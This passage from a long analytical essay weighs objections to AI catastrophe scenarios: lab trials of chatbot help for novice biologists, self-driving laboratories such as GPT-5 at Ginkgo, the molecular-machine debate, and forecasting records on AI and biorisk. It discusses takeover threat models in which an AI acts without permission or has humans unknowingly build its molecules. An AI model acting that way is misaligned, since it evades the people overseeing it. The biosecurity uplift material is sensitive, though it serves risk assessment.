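The other results suggest that AI may have helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though its lead on task A narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded at task A with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison leaves out 25 people and was one of several the researchers made. People with AI also succeeded at task A about six days sooner.

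Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. When they split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead.

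A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States points the same way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a simpler task that took about three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, and they say the trial was too small for statistically significant results.

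During the researchers' preparations, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, but people then complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

### Why the test and the trial differ

The virology test and the Active Site trial don't contradict each other, because a beginner can fail even when the model knows the answer. Experts wrote the test's questions, so each one contains the relevant details in the right vocabulary. A beginner may not know which details matter or what to ask next, and can't easily tell a good answer from a mistake stated confidently. The beginner then has to carry out the advice by hand.

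The opinions of the trial's participants fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the beginners failed only partly because they lacked manual skill, the reason the objection predicts. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they went through the AI group's conversations and notebooks for task B, where AI users did slightly worse. Before the bench work, participants had to make some decisions at a computer about materials and method.

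Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. According to participants' notebooks, only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and the models had often given them wrong advice. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which made almost all the trouble appear to be in the lab work, but many people had requested several options, only some of them right.

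Of the 60, 29 (48%) had a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the group. That is double the actual rate and well above the internet group's 18%. The estimate is probably too high, because people who ended up with a good plan despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. Even at that rate, more than half of those with a workable plan would have failed at the bench. The models' mistakes were about as large a barrier as lack of manual skill.

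This matters for predicting how much newer models would help, because better models would have made little difference if manual skill had been the whole problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. SecureBio helped to create the virology test and has an interest in showing that such knowledge matters, but its account of the notebooks is specific enough for others to check. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with the newer models, so a larger benefit remains a prediction.

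### How much skill can people pick up alone?

Jia and colleagues argue that critics who raise this objection treat skills of very different difficulty as a single barrier. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so ordinary laboratory skill can't be very rare.

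Most of those graduates had teachers, and the objection is about people who don't, so the internet group in the Active Site trial is better evidence. Hong and colleagues had expected task A to be hard because people traditionally learn its techniques from a mentor. More than half of the internet group, who had neither a mentor nor AI, completed it within eight weeks. Olvera's point about mentorship seems wrong for at least some basic skills, although these people learned by practising and watching videos as well as by reading.

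On each of the two harder tasks, fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded. That fits the view that basic technique is learnable but putting everything together is much harder. It also leaves a stronger version of the objection, about judgement and persistence over a long project, which the ease of task A doesn't refute.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial tested models from mid-2025. In an essay published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that four new leading models came out while it was running. Setting up the trial had taken four people more than a year. Trials that take this long will always test models that are out of date by the time anyone reads the results.

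More practised users might also do better. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, though that is an obvious thing to do when an experiment looks wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at task A. Skill in using a model may matter more than the amount of use, and four hours of training may not teach that skill.

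In other ways the trial was easier than what a person with bad intentions would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed. Some of the tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. A lone beginner would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention, but might have many months instead of 156 hours. METR's essay says we don't yet know whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

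The trial also provides little evidence about people who aren't beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that people working alone gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, and remain limited by their expertise and the physical work. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool their skills. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory.

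Some studies have tested written plans. In tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet, but assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. Reflection AI ran a planning exercise with 20 beginners before releasing its Beam model and found no statistically significant effect. It acknowledges that such an exercise doesn't measure laboratory skill. Because the same models can look transformative on a written test and barely useful in a laboratory, the review is right to warn against comparing estimates of uplift from such different kinds of study.

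In some scenarios, a beginner's lack of skill isn't an obstacle because machines do the difficult work, or trained technicians do it without knowing its purpose. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, for example, commercial laboratories make the molecules to order and the stranger only has to mix them. The tacit-knowledge objection is strongest against a scenario in which one untrained person does everything.

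### Verdicts on the tacit-knowledge objection

The claim about the models' knowledge has failed where written questions can test it. The claim about bench work has held up better in the only large trial so far, but that trial couldn't have ruled out a fairly large effect. The models' mistakes, which are the easiest part to fix, also explain much of the result. Neither the trial nor a virology score settles whether chatbots can help beginners.

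| Objection | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Language models lack experts' practical troubleshooting knowledge | Failed for written questions | Models have outscored expert virologists since 2025 |
| Laboratory skill comes from mentors, not from reading (Olvera) | Failed for some basic skills | Over half of the internet group managed task A without a mentor |
| A chatbot adds little to a beginner's success at the bench | Still standing | No significant effect on the core tasks, but a wide margin of error and no trial of newer models |
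| AI does not remove the expertise barrier to biological weapons (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley) | Still standing | Trials have tested separate, harmless tasks in a supplied laboratory |

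## Do physical experiments still set the pace?

Some critics of AI threat scenarios accept that an AI could become far more intelligent than any human, but deny that it could then do much quickly. They argue that it would still have to learn by experiment, which takes equipment, manual work and time. A robot that did the lab work would spare a beginner from needing manual skill, but it might not make the experiments any shorter.

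### Thinking and waiting

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the objection its best-known form in late 2008, in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He thought it very possible that a machine more intelligent than people would exist by 2045, but that "not much" would happen the next day. He was responding to a version of Yudkowsky's scenario in which the AI solves protein folding within hours and has its first molecular device within days. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. By "thinkism" he meant the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem will solve it. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age from the existing literature, because nobody has made the necessary measurements, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argued that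 experiments on living things take "calendar time", and that simulations don't avoid this because somebody has to check them against real cells, which grow at their usual speed.

Kelly expected AI to speed science up, perhaps significantly, but he ruled out instant discoveries in "the minute, hour, day or year" after such a machine appears. He concluded that "you can relax", which doesn't follow. A scenario that takes five years instead of a week gives people more chances to notice and intervene, but it could still end in catastrophe.

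A more detailed version of this objection came up in the 2012 LessWrong discussion that covered protein folding. The researcher who worked on motor proteins pointed out that scientists keep running into obstacles nobody foresaw, which a simulation can't include because nobody knows about them yet. Another participant concluded that an AI at the limits of existing technology would face "a long slog through empirical science, at human-grade speeds". Someone else replied that the necessary facts might already be scattered through papers nobody had connected, and that there was no good way to know how far an AI could get before it had to experiment.

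In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor extended the objection to experiments on people and organisations. They see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition" because new knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires such experiments. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a car that is still learning can hurt people. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor added that an AI can't overcome external bottlenecks by improving its own technical design.

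That is a sensible forecast of how fast a drug company will move. It is weaker as an objection to a threat scenario, because the AI or the criminal using it may not ask for permission. It also hardly applies to a test-tube reaction that can't hurt anyone.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It says self-driving cars take longer because today's AI needs far more data than a human to learn the same thing, and it sees no reason why that should last. But a teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving, and is learning something that other people already know how to do. An AI that learned as efficiently would need fewer experiments, though it still couldn't deduce a fact that nobody had measured and that existing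 data didn't imply. The AI Futures Project also concedes that industry has more barriers, since somebody has to build robots and refit factories, but it doesn't think they are insurmountable.

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. It also argues that people underestimate how much a good mind can infer from little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. The example is weaker than it looks, because those people had already seen Napoleon's portrait many times and needed the 168 bits only to pick out something they already knew.

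How much any of this helps depends on where a project's time goes. Suppose a project takes ten months: eight for planning, handling and analysis, and two for waiting for cells to grow. With perfect robots, an AI could cut the eight months to almost nothing, so the project would take about two months and run five times faster. A more intelligent AI could shorten the project further only by needing fewer rounds of growth.

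### Self-driving laboratories

In a cloud laboratory, robots run experiments that a customer specifies remotely through software. In a closed-loop or "self-driving" laboratory, software also chooses the experiments, using the measured results of each batch to plan the next. Most such laboratories avoid the need for dexterous robots by keeping samples in plastic plates of a standard size, which simple arms or tracks carry between instruments that each do one job.

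In 2009, a few months after Kelly's essay, a British team reported that a robot called Adam had formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. Adam's successor, Eve, is now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where researchers have added language models and automated reasoning to it. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes Eve identifying questions about brewer's yeast, recommending experiments and evaluating the results with "minimal human intervention". In *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*, Attwood (2026) reported that the University of Nottingham has built a self-driving laboratory for advanced materials.

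The best-known early claim for such a laboratory drew serious criticism. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its A-Lab had tried to make 58 new inorganic materials in 17 days and had succeeded with 41. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray measurements. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. In many cases, they argued, the software had misidentified a known material with disordered atoms as a new, ordered one. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots had clearly worked quickly, but the dispute was over whether the software had interpreted the results correctly, which faster robots would not improve.

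People also still have to look after the machines. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run day and night on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, with students on call to repair the robots remotely. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the builders say they aim to take over researchers' most laborious and time-consuming tasks.

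### GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks

One of the most detailed public accounts of a self-driving laboratory comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an attempt to make protein more cheaply with the contents of broken-up cells, which can still make protein. The researchers used a fluorescent protein because its glow makes the yield easy to measure.

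OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the mixtures, analysed the results and wrote notebook entries explaining what to try next. A program rejected any design the machines couldn't carry out. The robots then combined the ingredients, kept the plates warm and measured the glow. In six months they tested about 36,000 mixtures. The researchers found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds.

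The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another team had recently reported, and its yield was 27% higher.

Ginkgo's staff still prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials, and wrote all the instructions that controlled the machines. When GPT-5 flagged inconsistent results from identical mixtures, people reformulated some ingredients so the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that laboratory work involves "practical details that need experienced operators".

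It's hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 a web browser, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the other team's paper. The improved DNA and extract arrived at the same time. Nobody gave the same laboratory to a human team or an ordinary optimisation program for comparison. The $698 is the other team's published figure, based on its own materials and equipment.

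Each reaction usually took about 20 hours. Running all 36,000 one after another would have taken about 82 years, but the laboratory ran many at once, in six rounds. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, so if the laboratory could have run all of a round's plates together, the reactions would have accounted for about 3% of the project's six months. The rest went on things like preparing materials, fixing problems and waiting for machines that Ginkgo also uses for other work. Chemistry therefore hardly limited the pace of this project, and a bigger and better-organised laboratory could have gone much faster. This is evidence against the 2012 prediction of "human-grade speeds", at least for reactions that finish overnight. We can infer little from it about experiments on animals, where the waiting can take months.

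Smith and colleagues also ran into a problem that more robots wouldn't solve. A result from a small experiment may not carry over to a different container, let alone a factory. They retested the most promising mixtures by hand in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tubes. The winning mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre there, but only 0.29 in the small wells that the robots had used for screening, probably because less oxygen reached it in the wells. That was the lowest well yield of the paper's six finalists, so an AI that saw only the robots' yield measurements might well have discarded it. The researchers also tried another finalist on twelve other proteins, and it produced six of them in amounts visible on a standard test.

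### Hands for an ordinary laboratory

A robot as dexterous as a person could load the plates, unblock the machines and work in laboratories that haven't been redesigned for it. Two results from November 2026 suggest how close such a robot is. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

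These results are impressive, especially the second, since GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model. But laboratory procedures are long. If a robot performs each action correctly 96% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will get through 20 actions without an error about 44% of the time, and 50 actions about 13%. A robot can pick up a car part it has dropped, but spilling a sample may waste a week's work. Neither test involved laboratory work, so they measure general dexterity and don't show that a robot could replace Ginkgo's staff.

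### The dispute over molecular machines

Kelly's objection has held up best against the scenarios it was aimed at, which end with machines built from molecules. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that tiny machines could one day assemble products molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain machines that build molecules. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can't make the materials Drexler wanted. Their public exchange ended in 2003, and neither had persuaded the other.

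The broadest form of Smalley's objection is wrong, because bacteria are full of molecular machinery and copy themselves. People still disagree about whether anyone could build something much more general out of tougher materials.

In 2023, a computational physicist who runs nanoscale simulations looked into what had become of Drexler's programme. A small group of researchers had set out in the early 2000s to build a molecular factory. They expected to finish the first three of their four stages by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030. They published about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, all apparently theoretical. Only one team attempted experiments. It was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had begun as a critic of the idea. After ten months on diamond, the team had only a few poor images of the surface, and it moved to silicon, an easier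 material. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on diamond.

The theorists had spent years calculating which tool would place the atoms best, but the project got stuck because the experimenters couldn't see the surface well enough to tell whether a tool had worked. This is a good example of the unforeseen obstacles the motor-protein researcher described in 2012.

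The physicist guessed that machines of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Among enthusiasts, Drexler roughly estimated in 1995 that they would arrive in 2015, and Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that they would arrive by 2010. Both dates passed without any such machine. Chemists have built molecular devices by other means, including the lifts and muscles recognised by the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but none of these devices builds copies of itself.

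### Could an AI get it right first time?

An AI might try to replace the experiments with calculation. The laws that govern atoms are known well enough, but applying them exactly is impractical for all but the smallest systems. Describing the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt, using a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, would take 10^(3 × 28), or 10^84, numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which they have to check against experiments.

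A related essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argues that even a superintelligent AI couldn't design a new kind of self-replicating machine that works at the first attempt. Engineers can design a complicated circuit board that works first time only because other people have already tested every component thoroughly, and nobody has a catalogue of tested components for molecular machines. The essay claims that people could delay such machines by years, because the AI would need the help of first-rate laboratories, but not that the machines are impossible. It adds that the argument would weaken if factories became more automated or humanoid robots improved.

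One reader replied that the AI would need the computationally demanding simulations only for its basic components. After that, it could treat each component as a unit with known behaviour, as electronic engineers do with transistors. Researchers are also finding better approximations, some of them with AI. Yudkowsky replied that the objection's style of argument would also have ruled out AlphaFold.

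The founder of a company trying to build molecular machines gave the best answer to the comparison with AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, and no similar archive exists for artificial molecular machines. An AI could invent millions of approximate models that fit the published results, some of which are themselves wrong, but it would have no way to tell which model was right. On this account, AlphaFold removed a bottleneck in calculation only after biologists had spent decades on experiments.

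Another participant asked the founder to imagine 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but no useful experiments. The participant gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing a working machine. The founder gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back. The comparison assumes its conclusion, because we can learn quite a lot about chemistry from existing data but nothing about the fingers. The other participant suggested that the scientists could massively over-engineer their design so that it would work despite what they didn't know. Cautious engineers do this when they build bridges on uncertain ground. It works when they know roughly how large the errors could be, and Moriarty's experience with diamond suggests that people in this field often don't.

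The two sides agree about more than their tone suggests. The physicist thought it over 95% likely that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible. A critic of the physicist's essay gave much the same figure, and about a 50% chance that a million superintelligent AIs could build such a machine within a few years. Both said they were guessing. They differed mainly over how long the experiments would take and who would do them. The physicist argued that an AI relying on human laboratories has to work at their pace, and that people would first have to build any automated laboratory it used. The critic thought that people who merely followed an AI's instructions could work much faster than researchers do now, and that with a whole country's cooperation the automated laboratory might take less than a year to build.

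### Labour, waiting and scale

For experiments that fit into standard plates, robots can already run thousands of reactions in the time a human team would need for dozens, so an AI with access to a cloud laboratory is no longer limited to human speed for routine chemistry. People still prepare the materials and fix what goes wrong, but Smith and colleagues write that materials, not staff, now account for most of the cost.

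Chemical reactions and biological processes still take as long as they always did. A drug trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year, however many robots are available. An AI also needs a reliable model of the world to choose experiments and interpret their results. The A-Lab's critics thought its software had misidentified the materials the lab made, and Ginkgo's best-performing mixture looked unremarkable until somebody tested it in a tube. Scaling up then requires further experiments. An AI with enough laboratories could shorten the process by running more experiments at once and choosing them better, but nobody has yet shown that it could skip them for a technology as unfamiliar as molecular machines.

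The objection is therefore strongest against scenarios that take days and depend on something nobody has built, and weak against those that last several years or use only existing technology.

| Objection | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No instant discoveries in the first year of a smarter-than-human AI (Kelly, 2008) | Still standing | There is no agreed date from which to count the year |
| Beyond existing knowledge, an AI must work "at human-grade speeds" (2012) | Failed for routine experiments | Robots tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months |
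| The social costs of experiments put hard limits on new knowledge (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Still standing | The demonstrations used chemicals, materials and yeast, not people |
| Machines of Drexler's kind are impossible (Smalley) | Still standing | Nobody has built one |
| Such machines are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research (2023) | Still standing | The date is far off, and AI may change the rate |
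| An AI can't design a new self-replicating molecular machine without experiments | Still standing | Nobody has designed one, with or without experiments |

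## Did forecasters see these capabilities coming?

Most of the objections described so far were recorded because someone thought them worth remembering, and people tend to remember the embarrassing ones. Numerical forecasts are better evidence because the organisers of a forecasting study write the questions before anyone knows the answers, participants answer with numbers, and the organisers later score every forecast, including the dull, correct ones. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts".

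A low forecast differs from a feasibility objection because someone who gives an event a 5% chance still considers it possible. One such event happening doesn't prove them wrong. But if a group gives 5% to each of many unrelated events and half of them happen, the group was much too confident.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned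 to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

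A superforecaster who agreed with the group's forecasts for all four results, and treated the results as unrelated, would have given about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same advances in language models produced all four, so the misses are closer to one large miss than four separate ones. Even if the results were completely linked, the chance of all four couldn't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. This is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters were too sure progress would be slow, and weaker evidence that the experts were.

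The Olympiad result involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the models solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. A harder set might have delayed the medal. But this doesn't excuse the forecasters much, because AI could already solve problems that hard before it won the medal. In July 2026 several systems earned full marks.

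The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture both require building a lot of expensive equipment, whereas an AI test score can rise as soon as a company trains a better model.

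Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions suited these formulas because they concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend formula.

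The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-range risk to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument barely changed either side's views. Short-range accuracy didn't settle who was right, because its correlations with participants' estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. One reason may be that people who thought AI very dangerous made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. If their short-range forecasts looked like everyone else's, the results couldn't show whether they were right. So a superforecaster who was badly wrong about MATH may still be right about the risks by 2100.

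### Forecasts about biological risk

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, links a forecast of AI's abilities directly to an estimate of danger. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people was in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached various capabilities.

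The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect that before 2030, and they thought most of the other capabilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched such a team in April 2025, months after the survey. Models could probably also give strong answers to long written questions about biological threats by then, which was a second capability on the list.

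The mistake about timing matters because the 0.3% estimate depended on it. Suppose one expert held both median estimates, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026. That expert must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of passing by then, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Once AI had passed, the expert would have had to move to 1.5% to be consistent.

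The experts thought safeguards would reduce the risk. Their median estimate of it was 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Active Site's trial let the institute compare forecasts with what beginners did in the lab. Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the beginners would complete all three core tasks.

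| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected too much, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. Their largest error was about untrained people working without AI, almost a third of whom they expected to succeed. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the techniques were to learn. Judging by the medians, they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, although the same ranking appeared in more than three-quarters of the simulated resamples that Parry and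 colleagues ran.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate had been a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This time, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

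That starting figure of 0.3% is odd, because the median expert in the earlier study said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched top virologists on the test. AI had done so by the time of the new survey, yet a different panel, considering a very similar event, still put the risk at 0.3%. Some of the new panel may not have known about the test result, or may not have thought it meant much. Either way, people's predictions of what they would believe after an event seem to be a poor guide to what forecasters believe once it has happened.

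The forecasters also predicted what would happen if somebody repeated the trial with newer models. After they saw the result, their median forecast for the success rate of the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. The trial didn't justify such close agreement, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. The forecasters probably agreed partly because they had seen one another's forecasts.

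### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and their views suggest they were more likely than most people to overestimate AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

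| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

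The forecasts were about right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench Verified and somewhat low for OSWorld. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high.

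The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional competitions in which people look for specific weaknesses in programs. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents wrote and suggested two reasons for the error. Some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed, without extending the trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, which would be a mistake about how companies behave rather than about what models can do.

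A third possible reason is that AI Digest told respondents the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Forecasters who expected a gain of 27 points would have predicted 62% from the first figure and 72% from the second. If they reasoned this way, the outdated figure accounts for half of the error.

Respondents who gave a range were supposed to be 80% sure it contained the answer, and 70% of the ranges for Cybench did. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organization's staff, who expect fast progress, forecast the Cybench score particularly well but overestimated some of the other scores. Across all five tests, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later so, as in the tournament, accuracy over a year or so didn't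 show which long-range view was right.

The survey also asked about revenue and public concern. Respondents predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. AI Digest had again given them an old figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a current figure and growth of up to threefold, they would have guessed only about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

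Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard of meaningfully helping people with basic training. AI Digest had earlier expected no clear answer, since OpenAI replaced its rating system in April. A company's rating of its own model is a judgement about what the model might enable, so it's weaker evidence of real-world effect than the Active Site trial, which had people do the work.

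### Early results from 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a similar survey for 2026, which closed in January. They can't score it until the year ends, but some other forecasts for 2026 already look too low.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues set up in 2025, has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, as well as 60 superforecasters. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. That is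 real progress, but with so few problems it's weak evidence that AI is five years ahead of the forecast.

In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. By then, most of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

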